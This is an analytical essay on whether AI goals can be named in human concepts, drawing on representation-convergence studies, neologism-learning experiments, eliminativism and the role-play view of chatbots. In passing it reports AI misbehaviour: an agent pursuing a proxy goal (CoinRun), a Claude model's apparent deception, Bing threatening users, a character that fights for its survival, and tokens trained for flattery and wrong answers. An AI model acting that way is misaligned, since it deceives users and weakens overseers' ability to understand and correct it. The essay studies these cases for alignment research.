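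The alignment researcher John Wentworth is one of the hypothesis's main defenders. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looks for a "delta", a small difference in belief that accounts for many larger ones, between himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to kill everyone. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstractions. Yudkowsky had written that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. If he became convinced of it, he would consider a 99% probability of doom entirely reasonable. An AI might have no faithful equivalent of a human concept, or only one so long that training could hardly instill it, and then we could not rely on the AI to understand any instruction as we meant it. An AI that wanted to keep "humans" around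 might replace us with something that took fewer resources and fit its own version of the concept.

Yudkowsky's reply is more moderate than the line Wentworth quotes. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects its concepts about actions to differ more from ours, and its reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept, because what is easy depends on who is trying. An AI without anything like effort might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky also considers human values heavily reflective.

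If he is right, finding that an AI has our concepts of electrons and trees would be little evidence that we can describe its goals. Another commenter on the post replied that an AI needs a good model of human values to predict what people will do, so it will probably represent those values somewhere. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble human ones.

Wentworth's question also differs from ours. He asks whether human concepts have equivalents in the AI's vocabulary, but to state an AI's goal, we need its concepts to have equivalents in ours. A doctor has a layperson's concept of a headache and also distinguishes many kinds the layperson has never heard of. An AI could likewise have every human concept and many more, and its goal could depend on one we lack.

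### Tests of convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence for shared concepts. It proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn only from images and others only from text.

A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The numbers themselves differ from one network to another, so the researchers compared which inputs were close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each model, they listed every item's ten nearest neighbors. The score for a pair of models is the average share of neighbors that they have in common:

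score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbors listed for each, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' sets of neighbors for item i. Models that always agreed would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

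Some of the structure that models share also resembles human perception. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on text place colors at roughly the distances people perceive between them, and Huh and colleagues got a similar layout from how often colors occur together in photographs. They attribute convergence partly to broad training, because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. They acknowledge that this explanation doesn't cover special-purpose systems, which may do best with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. The CoinRun agent is one such system. They also note that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds would work.

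Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to agreement. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even when the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both problems, they shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only how far the real score exceeded a high score from the shuffled data.

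Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its neighbor score stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The correlation between ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. As language models became more able, they increasingly matched the vision models in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart the neighbors were.

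In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) suspected that distance was the real issue, so they measured overall layout without it. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted the links that two models shared. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, both on these links and on near neighbors, and more capable models generally agreed more. They then gave less weight to shared neighbors and links whose distances differed. When a 7% difference roughly halved the weight, agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbors and 35% for links. When the rule was ten times stricter, less than 6% remained. The trend toward more agreement among more capable models also faded.

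*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result. When the researchers went from a collection of 1,024 items to one of 15 million, the neighbor-matching score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small collection, two models may pick the same neighbor because no better match is available. In a larger one, a vision model can match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

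As the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the researchers kept the number of neighbors at 1% of the collection. So the two types of model share broad categories, but not much of the detail within them. You et al. used the same small collection as Huh et al., so the shared layout they found may be equally coarse.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether longer descriptions would help, which bears on the idea that a long enough description in familiar words can replace a missing concept. They gave language models captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs. Longer captions brought the language models closer to the vision models, but the improvement stopped at 100–250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of distances, agreement was still only 51–58% of that between two vision models. The captions may well have contained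 the relevant facts, since a language model can encode a fact without arranging its examples as a vision model does. Even so, a long description in one system's terms doesn't seem to reproduce the similarities that another system relies on.

These tests all compare models with other models, and the models learned from pictures that people chose to take and sentences that people wrote. On this evidence, I expect us to have words for the broad categories in such a model's goals, but I am much less confident that we have words for the fine distinctions. The evidence applies even less to agents because, as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes, researchers have hardly explored convergence in systems that predict the results of actions.

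### From similar representations to similar goals

If AI systems' concepts converged completely with ours, their goals would be much easier to describe, because even a horrible goal would be about things we had concepts for. A machine that maximized paperclips, for example, could have an ordinary concept of a paperclip. Convergence would not give AI systems the same goals as people, though, just as two chess players can see the same board and want opposite results.

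The convergence researchers have measured doesn't guarantee this much. Two people can agree about how similar any two shades are and still disagree about where green ends and blue begins. Neighbor scores measure agreement about similarity, while many goals depend on where a boundary falls. A system may also combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. The imaginary assistant that pursued a mixture of help and flattery wouldn't need any alien representations. John Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining words for machine concepts, and they don't think convergence makes such words unnecessary.

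*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that finding similar structures in two models doesn't settle what the structures represent. It warns against "mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation", and suggests looking at how systems use their representations in tasks. In CoinRun, for example, an internal state that tracked the coin during training would have tracked the far wall almost as well. If two agents both had such a state, comparing them would show that they were alike, but not whether either was pursuing the coin.

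### Explanatory optimism

Much research on the inner workings of AI depends on the hope that people can come to understand the concepts AI uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this hope as an explicit conjecture in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If people already have all the concepts a machine uses, they can understand them immediately. If they don't, they may still be able to learn some of the missing ones, as chess grandmasters have learned some from the program AlphaZero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for those that nobody could effectively translate into human terms.

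The principle of explanatory optimism is that AI systems have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behavior. The strong form is that people can understand everything important about that behavior, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they offer no arguments for the truth of the principle. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, can't succeed without it. That is a good reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence. They compare the principle to the fact that a general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some level of sophistication can all understand one another in a similar way. But they leave that level undefined, and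 simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could do all of a language model's arithmetic by hand and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

Even if explanatory optimism is true, existing concepts may not be enough, because people may need concepts that they could learn but don't yet have. Eighteenth-century chemists were capable of understanding oxygen, but they had to learn the concept before they could use it to explain why things burn.

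## The case for coining words for machine concepts

Chemists who learned the concept of oxygen also needed a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that AI researchers should likewise coin words for the concepts machines use. They also want new words that would convey human concepts to machines more precisely than existing words do.

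Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines group things differently. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with some concepts that machines can use and people can't. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was unlike the usual play of top human players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognized a general pattern that nobody had thought of. They expect differences even where the circles overlap. For example, a language model's concept of high-quality code probably isn't quite the same as a programmer's.

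In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at an AI alignment workshop, Kim (2023) applies the picture to safety. Kim expects that the machine behavior people are unprepared for will come mostly from the part of M outside H. There is little evidence for this so far, since ordinary English was enough to explain all ten cases in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

### How old words mislead

Hewitt and colleagues' best argument is that confirmation bias tends to make researchers accept familiar labels too quickly, because they hope to find recognizable things inside a network. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has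 worked out yet.

Kim's talk describes a case in which many researchers, including Kim, fooled themselves. They had developed methods for highlighting the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision, and the highlighted pictures looked sensible. In 2018, Kim and colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, which made its predictions random, but the highlighted pictures hardly changed. Kim blames the habit of pretending that M and H are the same. A simpler explanation, which Kim also gives in the talk, is that nobody had checked the methods against a clear goal. Either way, people had seen reasons in pictures that contained almost no information about the network's reasoning.

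A new word can also create the opposite bias. Hewitt and colleagues like that a new label encourages people to assume the thing is different and unknown, but sometimes it is neither. If investigators had coined a word for the Claude model's apparent deception about search results, they might have taken longer to trace it to a mistaken belief about prompt injection.

### Words of a useful size

A description of a network can be too detailed or too vague to be useful. All the network's numbers and the arithmetic that combines them describe it completely, but we still don't understand it. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is true of that chess program, but too vague to predict when the program will do it. Hewitt and colleagues think successful words fall between these extremes. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because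 there would be few occasions to use it, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. "Doomscroll" caught on because it is specific and people often need it.

People can also combine words. Anyone who knows "house" and "boat" can make a good guess at what "houseboat" means, and someone who had learned a word for a machine concept could negate it, qualify it or ask for more of it. Hewitt and colleagues add that the people who will use a new word must be able to learn it, a condition they borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on what pupils can learn with help.

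### Objections and replies

One objection is that bigger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that tiny, meaningless changes to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, for reasons people can't follow, and that the gap between models' concepts and ours should widen as machines outperform us. The second claim needs more support, because superhuman performance can come from speed and memory as well as from new concepts. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long division without using any concept that a schoolchild lacks. The studies of representational convergence are better evidence on this question, and they suggest that models share broad categories but much less of the detail.

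Others would rather map every circuit in a network, or insist that only an exact mechanical account counts as understanding. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps will keep up with larger models. They also point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm in any meaningful sense. Even people who demand an exact account accept some abstraction, since nobody thinks we should study a language model atom by atom.

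The most important objection to coining words is that we can always describe a new thing by combining words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this. They agree that "it may be possible to derive a natural language description for any concept", though the description could be long and cumbersome. But they deny that people could communicate well that way. It would be hard to talk about houses if we had to spell out what a house is every time we mentioned one.

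This makes their claim much weaker than Kuhn's. He held that some terms can't be defined in the old vocabulary, however long the definition, and that adding a term can mean giving up others. Hewitt and colleagues need only assume that long descriptions are inconvenient. Some of their examples suggest a stronger claim. Kim explains the Korean word *jeong* as an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow, then adds that a listener would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand it. That is closer to what Kuhn called learning a language. But the short explanation already tells an English speaker a good deal about what the word means.

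Even the weaker claim matters for goal attribution. An investigator who lists possible goals will think first of those with short names, and may reasonably consider simple goals more plausible before seeing any evidence. A goal that takes a paragraph to state would then be missing from the list, or start with a low prior probability, P(R), in the Bayesian formula for inferring goals from behavior. Coining a word for the goal makes it short to state. Coining one to explain a single puzzling result would be cheating, since any hypothesis looks simple once it has a name. The word has to stay useful in new situations, which is also Hewitt and colleagues' test for a successful neologism.

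### Training a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add words to a language model. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The rest of the network works only with these lists. In neologism learning, researchers add one token to the vocabulary and search for an embedding that gives it the meaning they want. The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

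The researchers first freeze the model, so that none of its existing numbers can change. They add the token and give it the embedding of some unrelated word to start from. Then they attach a request containing the token to ordinary questions, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. (The model can't read this label, so the spelling gives nothing away.) Each question comes with a chosen response that shows the desired behavior and a rejected response that shows the model's usual behavior. Training adjusts the new embedding, and nothing else, to minimize

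L = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − log σ(βΔ_c)

averaged over the examples. Here Δ_c is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, Δ_r is the same for the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term shrinks as the chosen response gains on the rejected one, and the second shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable in itself. Since the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new token.

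The team tried this with seven concepts, using 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. They measured how much of the gap between default and target behavior a token closed:

gap closed = (score with token − default score) / (target score − default score)

For example, Gemma's default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. With the token for this concept, answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. Across all seven concepts, the tokens closed an average of 92% of the gap. The exception was the token for long answers, which closed only 36%.

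The tokens also behaved somewhat like words, in that they could combine with other words, though only moderately well when trained on a single phrase. Hewitt and colleagues tested five of them, and the average fell from 101% to 75% in requests with different wording and to 52% in requests that combined two tokens. Training on a variety of phrasings, including some with "not", raised these figures to 96% and 76%.

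### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues were surprised that Gemma could often describe a new token in English, although no training example had described it. They call this self-verbalization. For example, Gemma described the token for incorrect answers as producing answers with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can make up such descriptions, so the team devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the token in the prompt with the model's description of it and checked whether the behavior stayed the same. They tested single-word synonyms and long descriptions. To produce the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. The table shows the share of the gap that each closed.

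| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, which gives some support to the view that existing words are enough, but a high score doesn't show that a description means the same as the token. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word from a small list or a random string of characters. It scored 127%, better than the training examples themselves, which came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. If a judge scores only wrongness, gibberish and a confident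 factual error both count as wrong, just as "get the coin" and "move right" both earned full marks on CoinRun's training levels.

The synonyms did badly, perhaps partly because of the embeddings the tokens started with. Hewitt and colleagues started the "like" token with the embedding of "single", and after training Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The flattery token also started as "single" and ended up with "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", which look like a blend of singleness and praise. Training seems able to change what a token does without erasing its original meaning.

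### The "lack" answer

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's blog post about the research, describes an early, informal experiment in which the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a token trained on single-sentence answers. One of the synonyms was "lack", which the team took for a failure because they had hoped for something like "concise". But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and a lack answer, Gemma wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the token, and reduced its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

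Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the token but that has the same effect on models' behavior. According to the blog post, "lack" even describes the token better than "single-sentence", because a plain request for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

Gemma's full reply makes the finding less mysterious. It explained the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed "lack", "no", "absence" and "void". Gemma invented this explanation, but it suits answers with very little in them, and a person guessing what a "lack answer" was might also try something minimal. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have picked up the association from similar training. It is unclear how special the word is, because in the main experiment asking for a "text" answer closed 60% of the same gap, while asking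 for a "record" answer closed none.

The example of "lack" shows that an English word can have associations for a model that readers don't suspect, even though the concept involved, terseness, is not alien. So if we ask an AI about its goals, it could answer accurately in familiar words and we could still misunderstand it.

### Concepts the experimenters didn't choose

Each of the seven target behaviors came from an English instruction to another model, such as "Be as concise as possible" or "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". The results are good evidence that a coined token can represent a concept, and that a model can sometimes describe that concept in English. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could find an unknown machine goal this way, because the experimenters knew what each token meant before they trained it.

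Two other experiments come closer. In one, the team trained three tokens together, one each for short answers, answers with many numbers, and "likely" answers, which Gemini rated more probable than a reference answer. People can define the last concept but can't reliably recognize an example. With the "likely" token, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% under few-shot prompting, where the team put five examples in the prompt instead.

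However, the token may have learned something simpler. Most of the "likely" training examples were also short, and so were 63% of the token's answers. The token for short answers produced likely answers more often than the "likely" token did, at a rate of 0.72. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the "likely" token can't just mean "short", because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical. Only 24% of those answers were likely, but that is still better than the 11% from few-shot prompting, so the token had probably learned something besides brevity, though perhaps not much.

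How well few-shot prompting compares also depends on the model. In a separate test on five of the seven simple concepts, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A capable model can apparently learn such concepts from examples without a new embedding, much as people do.

The other experiment, from the 2025 position paper, is the only attempt to learn a concept from the machine's own judgments. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a token, "good_M", on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, and refused to help when asked for an "extremely not good_M" one. It gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

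This is the right sort of experiment for naming an AI's goal, because the preference came from the model. The finding, that Gemma rates rich language higher and refusals lower, was easy to state in English. A small difference in scores also leaves a lot unexplained, and a model's ratings of answers needn't match what it tries to bring about when it acts.

### Does a word do more than a description?

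Follow-up studies have found mixed results on whether a trained token works better than plain English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. Their token for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, while the English instruction used to produce the training data closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the token closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When they asked Mistral about the second token, its replies sometimes contained made-up words, including "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these words were garbled attempts to produce the token itself.

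*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) provides better evidence for the value of a word. The researchers gave several models three worked examples of XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy much more than adding a correct description did. Neither helped with the opposite operation, XNOR. Berthon and colleagues point out that "XOR" is about fifteen times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so models have had more chances to learn what to do when they see it.

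So a word can be more useful than its definition, even when the definition is complete. The advantage apparently comes from having seen the word in many contexts, which no one has done with a newly coined word. A model can get those contexts from training, but people would have to get them some other way, perhaps by studying many examples, as Kuhn's physics students did.

### When nobody can read the message

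Neologism learning would be more useful for finding goals if it could recover something that isn't visible in the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, did this with a related method. They instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Nothing about animals is visible in these numbers, but training another copy of the model on them can pass on the preference. Hu and colleagues trained a string of 128 embeddings to make the model produce similar numbers, asked the model to put those embeddings into words, and kept the sentences that best fit the data. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. In one run, it began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

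This is impressive because the method turned unreadable data into a sentence anyone can understand. But the experimenters had planted the preference in plain English, so they knew an English description existed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because nonsense output could mean that the data contained a concept without an English name, or just that the search had gone wrong.

Their comparisons also show that a check like plug-in evaluation can miss most of what matters elsewhere if it tests a description only on the behavior used to find it. One rival method found a string of gibberish that closed about 63% of the gap in how well the model predicted the numbers. But when asked for its favorite animal, the model named the right one only 9% of the time with that string, compared with 98% with the original instruction.

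Failures of translation are common and often have nothing to do with missing concepts. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts, which are trained embeddings, into English. The translations kept an average of 32% of the embeddings' performance, even though many of the tasks came with written English instructions, so English clearly had words for them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that a model couldn't explain some trained embeddings when asked about them in isolation, but could often describe them exactly when the question preserved the context of their training. Researchers would need to rule out a badly framed question before concluding that a machine concept has no English description.

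### Naming what researchers find inside models

Most of these studies start with a concept and train a token to represent it. Work on the reverse task, starting with something inside a model and finding a name for it, is less advanced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines concepts to include those with no natural human description, but notes that most research concerns concepts people readily understand. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identifies which components of a model contribute to a prediction, but many of these don't match any word in the model's vocabulary. It refers to those by listing the other components that feed into them, and calls naming them "the open problem".

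Automatic labeling makes it easy to produce names, but not necessarily good ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of over 33,000 concepts, some labeled by a language model, and warns that such a model might give fluent names to statistical patterns that people wouldn't recognize as concepts. The researchers therefore compared the model's labels with ones that people wrote independently. Hewitt and colleagues' worry about confirmation bias applies here on a large scale, since people are less likely to look further once they have a plausible English label.

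Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest studying a pattern inside a model before deciding what it means. Researchers can refer to the pattern without knowing what it represents if they can specify where it occurs, measure when it is active, and change it to see how the model's behavior responds. Pierucci and colleagues would consider a pattern a candidate for a concept people lack if it stays stable and has consistent effects, but attempts to describe it keep producing weak or conflicting results.

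Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that models could have concepts people can't express. If a network could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be more ways of dividing those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, so every division has a description, but it could be impossibly long. The argument proves very little about actual concepts, because it applies just as well to the possible positions of a marble on a table. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary ones that no network uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and leave it to experiments to determine whether models use any concept that people can't express.

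A mismatch between familiar concepts can also be a sign that one is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine people who think the earth is flat and navigate by their distances from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round earth, a traveler who goes underground gets closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth. The researchers look for the same kind of contradiction in a model. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts in the model, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each to some unlabeled pattern. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", when

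sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For the travelers, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive. In simulations, the frustration score was higher for a round earth than for a flat one, as long as the researchers measured similarity by what mattered for the model's task.

The researchers already had the concept of depth and chose to leave it out. Still, investigators could use the method to learn where to look for a new word, which they can't learn by asking a model for synonyms. If they found a pattern this way and labeled it, the label would be a placeholder term, a word for something they knew only by its effects. The pattern also might not be a goal. A chess program can have an internal state that registers an exposed king even if the program doesn't try to expose kings, so calling a newly named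 pattern a goal would require separate evidence that the system acts to bring it about.

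## The case against describing AI systems by their goals

Critics of goal attribution question whether "goal" is the right kind of description for a pattern inside a model. If they are right, people looking for better names for AI goals are like chemists looking for a better description of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

The most radical critics doubt that even people have goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes their position, eliminativism, as the claim that everyday ideas about the mind are badly mistaken and that at least some of the mental states people ordinarily talk about don't exist. The philosopher Paul Churchland made the best-known case against the existence of beliefs and desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981).

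### Churchland's argument

Churchland's first premise is that our everyday way of explaining one another is a theory, which he calls folk psychology. If a friend goes into the kitchen, we may say that she wanted coffee and thought there was some in there. That explains her behavior only because we accept the rough law that connects wanting and believing:

(x desires that p) & (x believes that if q then p) & (x can bring about q) → x brings about q

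The law holds unless x has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting p. Churchland points out that it has the same structure as a law of physics such as F = ma, except that p and q stand for propositions instead of numbers. He also thinks "desire" gets its meaning from laws like this one, much as Kuhn thinks "mass" gets its meaning from physical laws. So if the laws about desire are badly wrong, "desire" may not refer to anything.

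He then argues that the theory is poor. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone runs to catch a fly ball. It doesn't explain how infants and animals learn, since they learn a great deal without language. It has hardly improved since Sophocles. And its categories don't connect with those of neuroscience and the rest of biology, which fit together well. Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. Lycan, another philosopher, says that nobody accepts eliminativism about beliefs and desires without qualification, and that its defenders treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

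The eliminativist argument is in some ways stronger for AI than for people. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, and Churchland describes the history of folk psychology as a long retreat from such explanations, until they were used only for people and the higher animals. Explaining a neural network by its desires reverses that retreat. People also attribute goals very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and other shapes and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Finally, a critic of AI goals doesn't have to claim that people have no desires, which is the part of eliminativism that most philosophers find incredible.

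Two of Churchland's complaints carry over less well to language models. He objected that explaining people by their beliefs and desires had made little progress in 25 centuries, but it is too early to call the approach stagnant for language models. It is also easier to check whether desires correspond to anything in the underlying mechanism of a network than in a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in the network.

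### Replies to Churchland

The obvious reply is that folk psychology works. If we know that a stranger has a ticket for a nine o'clock flight, we can make a good guess about where she will be at eight, and no neuroscientist could do better by scanning her brain. Churchland grants that this success is remarkable, but he thinks some of it comes from applying the theory only where it does well. He also notes that alchemists had practical successes, which they owed more to skills learned from a master than to their theory of spirits in matter. Similarly, when a goal description predicts an AI system's behavior in familiar cases, that is weak evidence that it will do so in unfamiliar ones. "Get the coin" predicted what the CoinRun agent would do in every training level, but it often failed when the coin was moved.

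Functionalists reply that a desire is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of, so neuroscience can't show that there are no desires. AI researchers need something like this view, since nobody could attribute goals to silicon without it. Churchland parodies the reply with an alchemist who says that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being shiny, melting when heated and so on, so chemistry is no threat to alchemy. Any bad theory can be defended this way. The parody works against functionalists who refuse to let evidence count, but some functional descriptions can be shown to be false. "Reach the wall" is a claim about what the CoinRun agent does, and it turned out to be wrong when the agent ran through a permeable wall.

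Churchland attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor the more cautious reply that psychologists may have to refine folk psychology but won't have to discard it. Churchland objects that this assumes the correct theory will look roughly like the one we have. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the matter as settled in advance, but it gives no reason to expect replacement rather than revision. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the cautious view for language models. It argues that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to them, if we understand those states in undemanding terms. Further evidence could override that reason, and attributing consciousness would take much more justification.

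Some philosophers have also argued that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't show that language models have beliefs, because a person can consistently believe that they don't.

### Characters that a model plays

Critics of describing AI systems by their goals need another way to describe them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the most influential proposal. A language model trained only to predict text does nothing but assign a probability to each word that might come next. If the text so far is a conversation with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. On this view, the model is playing a character, and the beliefs and goals belong to the character, not the model.

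Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can give answers that fit its previous ones without ever having chosen an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. At any point, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

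The idea that a model plays different characters explains some behavior that is puzzling if the model has one goal. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was polite to most users but threatened some of them and told others it loved them. The rejected lover and the AI that fights for its survival are both familiar from fiction, so the model is more likely to play them when a conversation starts to resemble such a story. On this account, users who get a chatbot to misbehave have prompted a different character rather than uncovered a hidden goal.

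The account also suggests tests. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer something false about a used car. If it is making things up, it will give a different answer each time the reply is regenerated. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep giving the same answer. If it is playing a crooked dealer, its lies should depend on what the customer already knows, since it can't mislead someone about the car's age if they know it.

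Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to models without further training, and said that the distinction between a model and its characters might start to break down after reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily. A chatbot playing 20 questions can also commit itself to an object by writing it down in hidden reasoning. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that if a chatbot has access to email or a bank account, a character that wants to survive can do as much harm as an agent that really wants to. To predict that harm, we would still ask what the character was trying to bring about, so describing the chatbot's behavior as role-play assigns the goals to the character instead of eliminating them.

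### Looking for preferences inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how deeply characters, or personas, differ. They had two open models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and used the choices to calculate a score for each task. They then found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The direction also had a causal effect on Gemma's choices. The researchers could move the chance that it chose a given task from about 1% to about 99% by pushing its activity one way along the direction on one task and the opposite way on the other.

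Churchland imagined a future neuroscience that described mental states as shapes in a space of several dimensions, with no place for desires. Gilg and colleagues studied two models in roughly those terms and found something that resembles a desire. This is some evidence against dropping preferences from our descriptions altogether, at least for these two models.

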